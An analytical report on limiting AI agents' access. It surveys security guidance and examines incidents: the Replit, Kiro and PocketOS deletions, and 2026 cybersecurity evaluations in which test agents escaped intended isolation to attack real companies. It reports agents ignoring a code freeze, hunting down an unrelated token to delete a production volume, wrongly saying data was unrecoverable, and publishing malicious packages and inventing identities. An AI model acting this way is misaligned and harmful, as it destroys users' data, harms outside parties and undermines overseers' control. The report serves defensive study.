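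The review at launch can then use a record of what the agent did in the pilot, which wasn't available earlier. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends using software to compare an agent's permissions with its logged activity, then having a person who knows about upcoming work check whether any unused permissions are there for it. The shop's software would flag three of nine permissions. A person could see that two came with the administrator's key, that the third came with a borrowed account, and that the agent needs none of the three. AWS recommends that reviews continue after launch on a schedule based on risk, with frequent checks for agents that can change production data. It warns against copying the annual schedule that companies use for staff, because an agent can gain tools and permissions much faster than a person does. Amazon sells most of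 the software these pages recommend, but a small shop could do the comparison with a spreadsheet.

Government guidance puts more weight on the initial grant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one scenario, similar to the shop's, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies favour checking authorisation each time the agent acts, because a permission that was reasonable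 at deployment can become inappropriate later.

If companies followed the advice about low-risk tasks, the refund agent might not exist. In 1Password's survey, 71% of respondents said their agents had access to sensitive data. This doesn't quite show that companies ignored the agencies, because the survey began less than four weeks after 1 May, the date NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives for the guidance.

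The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also tells organisations that an agent they can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", and that agents should have the minimum access for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC now asks firms to work out how much autonomy a system needs, and what could go wrong, before they deploy it. Formal guidance is still to come.

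OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, attributes "excessive agency" to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, according to a summary by Salomon and colleagues. Its remedies include least privilege, confirmation before high-impact actions, and complete mediation (checking every request against the rules), another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975. A reviewer could use the three causes as a checklist at launch, but they don't set a date for checking the agent.

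The same is true of Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers. It arranges its advice by the parts of an agent system, such as the model and the tools, rather than by stage. The Forum asks companies that deploy agents to apply least privilege. A more ambitious version would give an agent each permission for one task and remove it when the task ends, but the Forum treats this as an open research question and notes that it would be awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day. Companies can already review an agent's access at launch, though this is a cruder control.

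### Who answers for the access

Somebody has to be willing to take a permission away, which is easier if one person is responsible for the agent. 1Password asked who was held accountable in practice for what agents do. Team or department leaders were the most common answer, at only 24%, followed by the person using the agent (19%), company leadership (17%) and the security team (13%). Five percent said the agent itself. Atwell reports that 65% named somebody else when asked who ought to be accountable.

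Experts also disagree about who is responsible. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved the agent's purpose should own the outcome, while the head of security owns the limits on its access. He adds that if nobody can name an agent's owner, it "shouldn't be in production". Jason Meller of 1Password would hold whoever authorised the access responsible, "regardless of who was typing the prompts". At the shop, the manager who approved the refund project would own the outcome under Nandakumara's rule, while Meller's would make the developer responsible for supplying her own key, or whoever let her do so.

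Meller's rule has the advantage of applying to a specific act, and cloud systems can usually record who performed it. But it could be unfair to a junior developer whose manager wanted a demonstration quickly. The NCSC's version avoids some of this unfairness. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy, the access, the safeguards and the consequences, with those roles settled before anyone connects the agent to real systems. A manager who had to take responsibility for the bank-account permission in advance would probably ask why the agent needed it.

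### Whether companies do the review

There is little evidence on actual practice, and most of it is indirect. SecureWorld reports that chief information or technology officers approve agent deployments in 54.5% of organisations, and heads of security in 15.8%. Someone senior therefore usually approves the deployment, but that doesn't show that anyone read the list of permissions. Many agents also seem to lack a defined owner. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had one.

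Other figures suggest that checks are getting rarer. JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US, and ITPro reports that a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. These figures cover individual actions, not launches, and such a steep fall may partly reflect different respondents. But a company that drops approval for individual actions relies more heavily on the limits it set beforehand, which makes an unreviewed key more dangerous.

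Meller told Help Net Security that the first sign of improvement would be companies consulting their security staff before deploying an agent. He says companies now deploy first, add controls later, and write a real policy after an incident. He is generalising from his own experience, and his employer, 1Password, sells such controls.

None of the published surveys reports whether anyone removed permissions when an agent went live, though a company could check this in its own records in an afternoon. In the refund agent's table, the pilot and launch rows are identical. If a real agent's records look the same, either a reviewer found nothing to remove or nobody checked. A dated sign-off of the kind AWS recommends would show which happened.

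## Would narrower access have prevented the known failures?

The companies involved in three well-known failures have made public statements about them, so it is possible to examine what a narrower credential would have changed. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database. In December 2025, Amazon had an outage involving its coding agent Kiro, although Amazon denies that AI was the cause. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

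These cases can show how broad access turned an agent's mistake into a loss, but not how often that happens. The same three failures could have occurred among 10,000 agents with production access or among 10 million. Published failures also over-represent broad access. If a narrow credential had blocked the PocketOS deletion, the agent would have received an error message, and the founder would have had no reason to write his post, which drew millions of views.

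### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, spent nine days "vibe coding" a web app, which means he described what he wanted in plain language and let an AI write the code. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press article reposted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin built it entirely on Replit, using its agent and database.

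Replit's standard setup let the agent change live data from the start, without any developer pasting in an administrator's key. SaaStr explains that Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze.

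The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while the article reposted by the University of Alicante credits Replit.

Lemkin and Replit mostly agree about what happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". They agree less about the agent's motives, which nobody can establish. SaaStr describes an attempted cover-up, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, which could explain its wrong answer about them without intent to deceive. The claim that the agent "panicked" comes from its own reply to Lemkin's questions, and a language model can write a plausible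 explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true.

Replit announced changes within days. It gave apps separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* (Digital Watch) reports that the separation was initially a beta feature. Replit also made restoring data easier, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a code freeze. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements".

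Replit says the agent now reads production data through a read replica, a copy it can't change. Replit's *Data recovery* also describes how to restore the production database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on one of its paid plans.

A key limited to a development database would have prevented the deletion if the real contacts had been stored in a separate one, but Lemkin's app had only one database. A read-only key to that database would have protected the records. It would also have stopped the agent from doing much of its job, since an agent that builds an app usually has to create tables and write test data. Replit had to separate the databases before anyone could usefully narrow the agent's access.

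Separation can also fail if people undo it. If a developer copies real customer records into the development database because invented ones make poor test data, the agent can reach real records again. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepts the reasons for having two databases but finds the arrangement "a little annoying" during active development and asks how to go back. One reply suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the setup in which Lemkin lost his records.

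### Kiro, December 2025

Much less is public about the Kiro outage. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, and Engadget, drawing on that report, said it lasted 13 hours. In its response, Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on), but doesn't say which permissions were wrong or who had set them. It also doesn't describe the task an engineer had given Kiro or the action that interrupted the service.

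Amazon says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. The lack of complaints fits a small outage, but people check Cost Explorer only occasionally, so many customers could have missed an interruption that lasted hours.

Amazon attributes the December outage to "user error", not AI, and says the Financial Times's report of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December outage may conflict less than they seem to, because a person could have misconfigured the role and Kiro could then have chosen the harmful action. Amazon's explanation covers why the action was possible, but not why a person or Kiro took it.

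If Amazon is right, a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage almost by definition. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what the engineer's work required. If the job was to replace part of a live system, the role would have had to allow deletion, and Kiro could still have deleted the wrong part. Amazon's new peer review would help in that case too, because a second person can question access that the engineer legitimately needs.

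### PocketOS, April 2026

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. His company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

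To do this, the agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

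TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that PocketOS was running the agent against live infrastructure and not strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. He may well be right, but the token let the agent reach production from there. In Parkinson and colleagues' terms, the agent's effective authority included the live database, whatever its instructions covered.

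The date is also in dispute. Leib's 2026 ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that the deletion happened on Saturday 25 April. Crane published his post that day, and in it he refers to "yesterday afternoon" and to a Friday. He also describes 23 April as the day before the incident, so Friday 24 April is much more likely. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* gives that date too.

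#### What happened to the backups

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and Crane's customers, the rental firms, couldn't see who they were. His newest usable backup was three months old. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

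Narrower access could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, though the data has apparently been recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss", but that summary was written by an AI and seems to be out of date since the recovery.

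Crane said that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared with it. Railway warns customers in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advises them to export separate copies. But Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. He adds that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which leaves some doubt about whether they were deleted.

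There was therefore probably a recent backup that Crane could not use, although he feared that none existed. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But the rental firms had already waited more than a day before that contact. None of these statements identifies which copy Railway used.

#### What the token allowed

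Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it gives full control, and that customers can't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, and that this one had access to the whole account. Railway's *Public API* lists three types that customers can create in the dashboard:

- An account token can do anything its owner can do, across all the owner's projects.
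- A workspace token covers one workspace, such as a team's.
- A project token covers one environment in one project, such as staging.

Crane was therefore wrong that customers couldn't limit a token to one environment. But Railway doesn't describe any of the three as limited to particular operations, such as changing domains. (Outside apps can use OAuth instead, with permissions that each user approves.)

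Custom domains usually belong to a live service, so a narrower token for managing them would probably have covered the production environment. Unless Railway restricts project tokens in some way its documentation doesn't mention, that token could also have deleted the production volume. A token limited to staging would have kept production safe, but Crane couldn't have used it to manage live domains. This weakens Railway's claim that "the right scope existed", because Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

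Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens didn't make it obvious which token to choose, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. Crane says he had no idea the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known.

#### What each company said and changed

Crane blames Railway and Cursor. He says his project had explicit safety rules and that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He also reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in December 2025, after an agent ran commands despite a user's instruction not to run anything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News had asked both for comment.

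Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that a chatbot reported about itself. Railway confirms the deletion and the use of the token, but the agent's claim that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging depends on the confession. One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and didn't mention databases.

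Crane says the model he was using, Opus 4.6, was "the best model the industry sells". That was slightly out of date, because it had been Anthropic's flagship only until mid-April, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. This doesn't much affect his argument that he hadn't caused the failure by choosing a cheap model.

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions to call an old part of the API. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but that part of the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announces the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's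 level of access clearer.

Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so the delay would have let him repair it quickly instead of losing a weekend. It would help less with damage that takes a week to notice. The delay protects whole volumes, not the rows inside a database, so it wouldn't have undone a deletion like the one at Replit, where the agent ran commands on the data.

Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. An agent with a shell tool could still use an old account token it found on the same computer, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

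In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a later thread on Railway's forum, dimau asked for a read-only token that would let an agent inspect production without changing it. The accepted answer was that Railway has no such token. The suggested alternative was to use the MCP server and instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but such an instruction is only text, like Lemkin's code freeze.

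Another customer, sungkhum, raised the PocketOS case on the same forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One person replied that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. This is good advice and would have prevented the deletion without any change to Railway's tokens, but it depends on people knowing which keys reach production, and Crane says he didn't know.

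### How far the model's own choices matter

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both had a safer option. The Replit agent could have told Lemkin that the queries were empty, and the PocketOS agent could have asked Crane about the credential. A better model might have done so, and then the broad access would have caused no harm that day.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models use more privilege than they need. This is the 544-scenario study that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Each scenario gave an agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any one of the six could complete the task alone. For example, an agent asked about a calendar might choose between a tool that only reads the calendar and one that also opens emails and files.

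Yang and colleagues call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if the agent hasn't yet ruled out a less privileged tool that could do the job. Two other models checked that every tool was adequate, and human reviewers then audited the scenarios. These checks matter because using a powerful tool is reasonable if the weaker ones can't do the job.

The agents had up to five turns. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. An agent could then retry the tool, switch to another low-privilege tool or move to a more powerful one.

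Six models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst were two small ones, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Three models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, stayed below 10%. This range suggests that a company's choice of model substantially affects how often its agents make over-privileged choices.

Failures made this behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios. It chose one in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. About nine in ten of its over-privileged choices (48 of 53) came after it had tried something narrower. In the 35 cases where two of the three narrow tools had failed, trying something different may have been sensible, and a person might have done the same. But an agent that turns to higher-privilege tools when blocked is a particular problem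 if somebody has left an administrator's token where it can find it.

The PocketOS agent was also blocked before it searched for a token, and the Replit agent had received empty results before it deleted anything. The resemblance is suggestive, but the study doesn't explain either case. Its agents worked in a simulation and had permission to use all six tools, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a credential it hadn't been given. The study also tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, while Crane used Opus 4.6.

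Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate of over-privileged choices, about 14 of the 544 scenarios (2.6%) when its results by type of risk are added up. An agent with that rate would still have a 93% chance of making at least one such choice in 100 independent scenarios of this kind. The real rate is probably lower, because real tasks seldom offer three needlessly powerful tools and a run of failures. Most over-privileged choices also do no damage. But while a careful model is less likely to make a harmful choice, its care doesn't limit the damage that choice could do.

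#### Can training or instructions fix it?

General safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It did that well on two small models, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This isn't very surprising, since a request to look up a calendar entry isn't harmful, even if the agent chooses too powerful a tool to do it.

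Telling models to prefer the least privileged tool reduced the problem, but the effect weakened once tools failed. Lemkin and Crane also relied on written instructions, and their agents went wrong in similar circumstances.

Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools and penalised them for moving to higher-privilege ones too early. Before this training, Qwen3-8B used more privilege than it needed in 64.9% of scenarios. Afterwards it still did so in 27.0%, and its scores on general tests changed little.

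Suppose the shop's refund agent tries to export the customer list on one ticket in 10,000, or about once every five days. A model that did this a tenth as often would try about once every 50 days. A key without export permission would block every attempt, whichever model the shop used. But the agent has to be able to issue refunds, so no key can prevent every wrong refund. For those, the shop has to rely on a better model, a cap on each payment or some way to get the money back.

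### Credential, platform or model?

The table sets out what each kind of change would probably have done in the three cases.

| Case | Narrower credential | Platform design | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented the deletion, but only with a second database | Separate databases would have protected live records | Obeying the freeze would have prevented it |
| Kiro | Would have prevented the outage, if Amazon's account is right | Peer review might have caught the mistake | Unknown, because Amazon hasn't described the action |
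| PocketOS | A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion | A 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo | Asking Crane about the mismatch would have prevented it |

A narrower credential would probably have prevented all three failures, but not everyone involved could easily have chosen one. Lemkin's platform gave him only one database. Crane could have picked a narrower token, but apparently not one that could manage his live domains and still be safe to leave near an agent. His most effective precaution would have been to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it. Amazon, by contrast, runs its own cloud and could presumably have written whatever role it wanted.

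In the Replit and PocketOS cases, changes to the platform made the largest difference. Replit could protect every new app by separating the app's databases, and Railway could make API deletions reversible for all its customers. A customer who narrows a token protects only one company, and must first know that the token is too broad.

Neither Lemkin nor Crane seems to have knowingly traded safety for speed or usefulness. Both say they didn't know what their agent could reach. If that's true, they can't have granted the access deliberately to save a demonstration or handle unexpected tasks. Their accounts fit ordinary misconfiguration better than the other explanations, and much of that misconfiguration came from the platforms' defaults. Both men had an interest in saying they didn't know, but Masad and Abdelwahab each admitted faults in their own products, which supports what they say.

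Haste may still explain why nobody tested the domain token before saving it. Crane told ABC News that people are using these tools while "moving at lightning speed", and that he had thought his company was protected. A developer with more time might have tested the token, although nothing about how Railway issued it would have prompted that.

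## Do the AI companies keep their own test agents away from live systems?

Lemkin and Crane both say they didn't know what their agents could reach. The AI companies have less excuse, because they employ specialists in this kind of risk and can afford isolated test environments. When they test a model's hacking skills, they also know beforehand that the agent will try to break into systems. If their test agents still get access to live systems, inexperience can't fully explain why agents elsewhere have broad access.

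In 2026, test agents got that access in two ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for AI developers, left a connection open by mistake. (OpenAI's agents also got past an isolation barrier in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that was a failure of containment rather than access that somebody had given them.)

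None of these agents is known to have held a key to its developer's own production systems. They had network connections to other people's systems, and some found passwords and keys. The comparison with the shop's refund agent is therefore loose, but both cases raise the question of why an agent had more access than its task needed.

### The connection that Irregular left open

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explains how three of its Claude models ended up attacking real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the public internet, which Anthropic blames on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation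 partner".

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, collecting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

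Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Three other developers have since disclosed similar cases. In each, the agent was meant to stay on a simulated network that Irregular had built.

| Developer | Made public | What the models broke into | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
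| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations, plus others in the incident found later | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | A connection left open inadvertently |

Adding up the third column may count some victims more than once. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several customers attacked the same real domain, which matched the name Irregular's engineers had invented for the fictional company. The engineers had checked the name but missed the site because it was obscure.

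Google's tests took place in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model guessed a password at the company that shared the fictional name. In two other runs, it found credentials in public online repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google didn't think it needed to disclose them because the model had done no damage.

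### Why nobody noticed for months

These incidents go back to at least January, but Anthropic discovered the problem only on 23 July, when it began reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack. The two victims it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic's first review found only six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing a harmful one. Irregular says that the attacks usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and that ordinary monitoring software is little help because it flags most of what a model does in a hacking test.

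But the open connection could have been found without discovering an attack. Trying to load an outside website from inside the test environment would probably have revealed it before the first run. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped. Like the refund agent's unneeded permission to export the customer list, the extra access produced no visible signs, so someone had to look for it.

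### What caused the mistake?

The companies mostly name the mistake without explaining how it happened. A "misunderstanding" could mean that Anthropic asked for isolation and Irregular missed the request, or that each thought the other would close the connection. Neither company has said which. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one.

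Even less is public about Meta's case. Reuters (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. One of Mann's unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Meta promised a full report once it had the facts.

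Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, speaking at a conference in London, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressures. "Time pressures" is Bloomberg's paraphrase. In the words it quotes, Lahav says only that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". But Irregular's own post does describe tight deadlines, typically 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing that can involve thousands of simulations. Globes puts the company's staff at about 35.

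The head of the company that made the mistake apparently named haste as a cause, which is the closest thing the pressure view has so far to a first-hand account. He hasn't said which check his staff skipped or whether they would have done it with another week. A 72-hour deadline could explain why nobody checked the connection before one test, but it explains less well why nobody checked between January and July, unless staff faced such deadlines throughout.

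### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In late July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks in its own research environment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents needed the open connection to download tools, and that AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

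The agents were authorised to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI (2026), whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, says the prompt identified those networks and named several systems as out of scope. But the prompt didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for, and their connection wasn't limited to downloads.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the runs. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which is about 21% of the 43 runs with that model. That rate needs some caution because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

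AISI's 10 in 122 and Anthropic's six in 141,006 also count different kinds of runs. AISI's agents all had internet access and had to use it, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access, including many that presumably stayed cut off from the internet. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that deliberate access is thousands of times more dangerous.

AISI's reasons are good, but a list of approved download sites would have satisfied the first without giving access to the whole internet. GitHub would probably have been on that list, and the worst behaviour took place there, so AISI would also have had to allow downloads but block posts. The second reason is harder to satisfy with any list, because a human attacker can write to anyone.

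AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Rehberger describes. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access but hadn't done so here.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August, reports that the company paused its internal tests briefly and kept outside tests of unreleased models paused until it had new conditions in place. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Software now monitors the company's internal tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the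 action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to these practices, among others:

- The test environment has no internet connection by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Keys for the model's own service stay outside the environment.
- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
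- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts.
- A monitor that knows the limits follows the run and ends it if the agent crosses them.

The default matters more than the wording of the prompt, because a prompt is only text, as Lemkin's code freeze was. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

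The same post says that Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, so it wasn't a response to the incidents. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which is much the same control that Irregular's environment lacked. Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

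AISI is building finer controls for its simulated networks, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will now grant internet access only when someone has justified it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access.

OpenAI also tightened its own test environments after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said this took "substantial engineering work" and came at "great cost". OpenAI kept a significant number of its most sensitive workloads paused until it could move them to environments that met the new standard. By contrast, Lahav told the London conference that Irregular's fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. Closing a connection that somebody left open takes much less work than building an environment that can hold a capable and persistent agent.

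### Which explanations fit?

Misconfiguration best explains the Irregular cases, since everyone involved says that nobody meant the agents to have internet access. Four of the best-resourced AI developers in the world relied on a tester whose isolation wasn't working, and none of them noticed for months, which is evidence against the claim that careful organisations avoid such mistakes. Anthropic says it had largely depended on one defence, the configuration of the environment. The four disclosures concern what Irregular describes as one problem, so they are weak evidence of how often other testers make the same mistake.

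The time it takes to write narrow permissions explains very little about why test agents could reach live systems. Blocking all internet access is about the simplest limit to write, and Irregular did it within a day of learning about the problem. Time may have mattered more at AISI, where the agents needed some access and a suitable rule would have taken longer to design.

AISI's runs are good evidence for the usefulness view, because experts who understood the risk chose broad access to get a better test. Irregular also argues that some tests need the internet to be realistic. That is a reasonable argument for allowing internet access in future tests, but it can't explain a connection that Irregular says it left open by accident.

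The testers protected their own systems. Anthropic says its evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, and AISI isolated its agents from the rest of its network. But the testers left open a connection to other people's systems, whose owners hadn't agreed to take part. Irregular notes that most security tools protect the organisation that installs them, and few protect outsiders from an agent running inside it. The shop had a similar incentive to give its agent too much access when its customers would bear most of the loss.

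## Can narrow permissions be made cheap enough to use?

Irregular could close its open connection in less than a day because its test agents weren't supposed to have internet access at all. The shop's refund agent is harder to restrict, since it has to read live tickets and move real money. A developer who can't spend a month listing permissions can instead have a person approve each action, have a second model review the actions, confine the agent to a sandbox, or have software write the permissions. These options take less work, but each still takes up people's time or keeps the agent from finishing some tasks.

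### Asking a person every time

Approval prompts take almost no work to set up and leave the agent's broad key in place, but they help only if somebody reads them.

The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite is for Claude Code and comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's August 2026 post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives a rate of 97%. Neither rate shows how many of those requests should have been approved.

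The August post also describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for prompts. But even if the refusal rate had been three times as high, testers would have approved more than half of the dangerous commands.

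Developers describe themselves as more attentive than that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. (These add up to more than 100%, so some people gave more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

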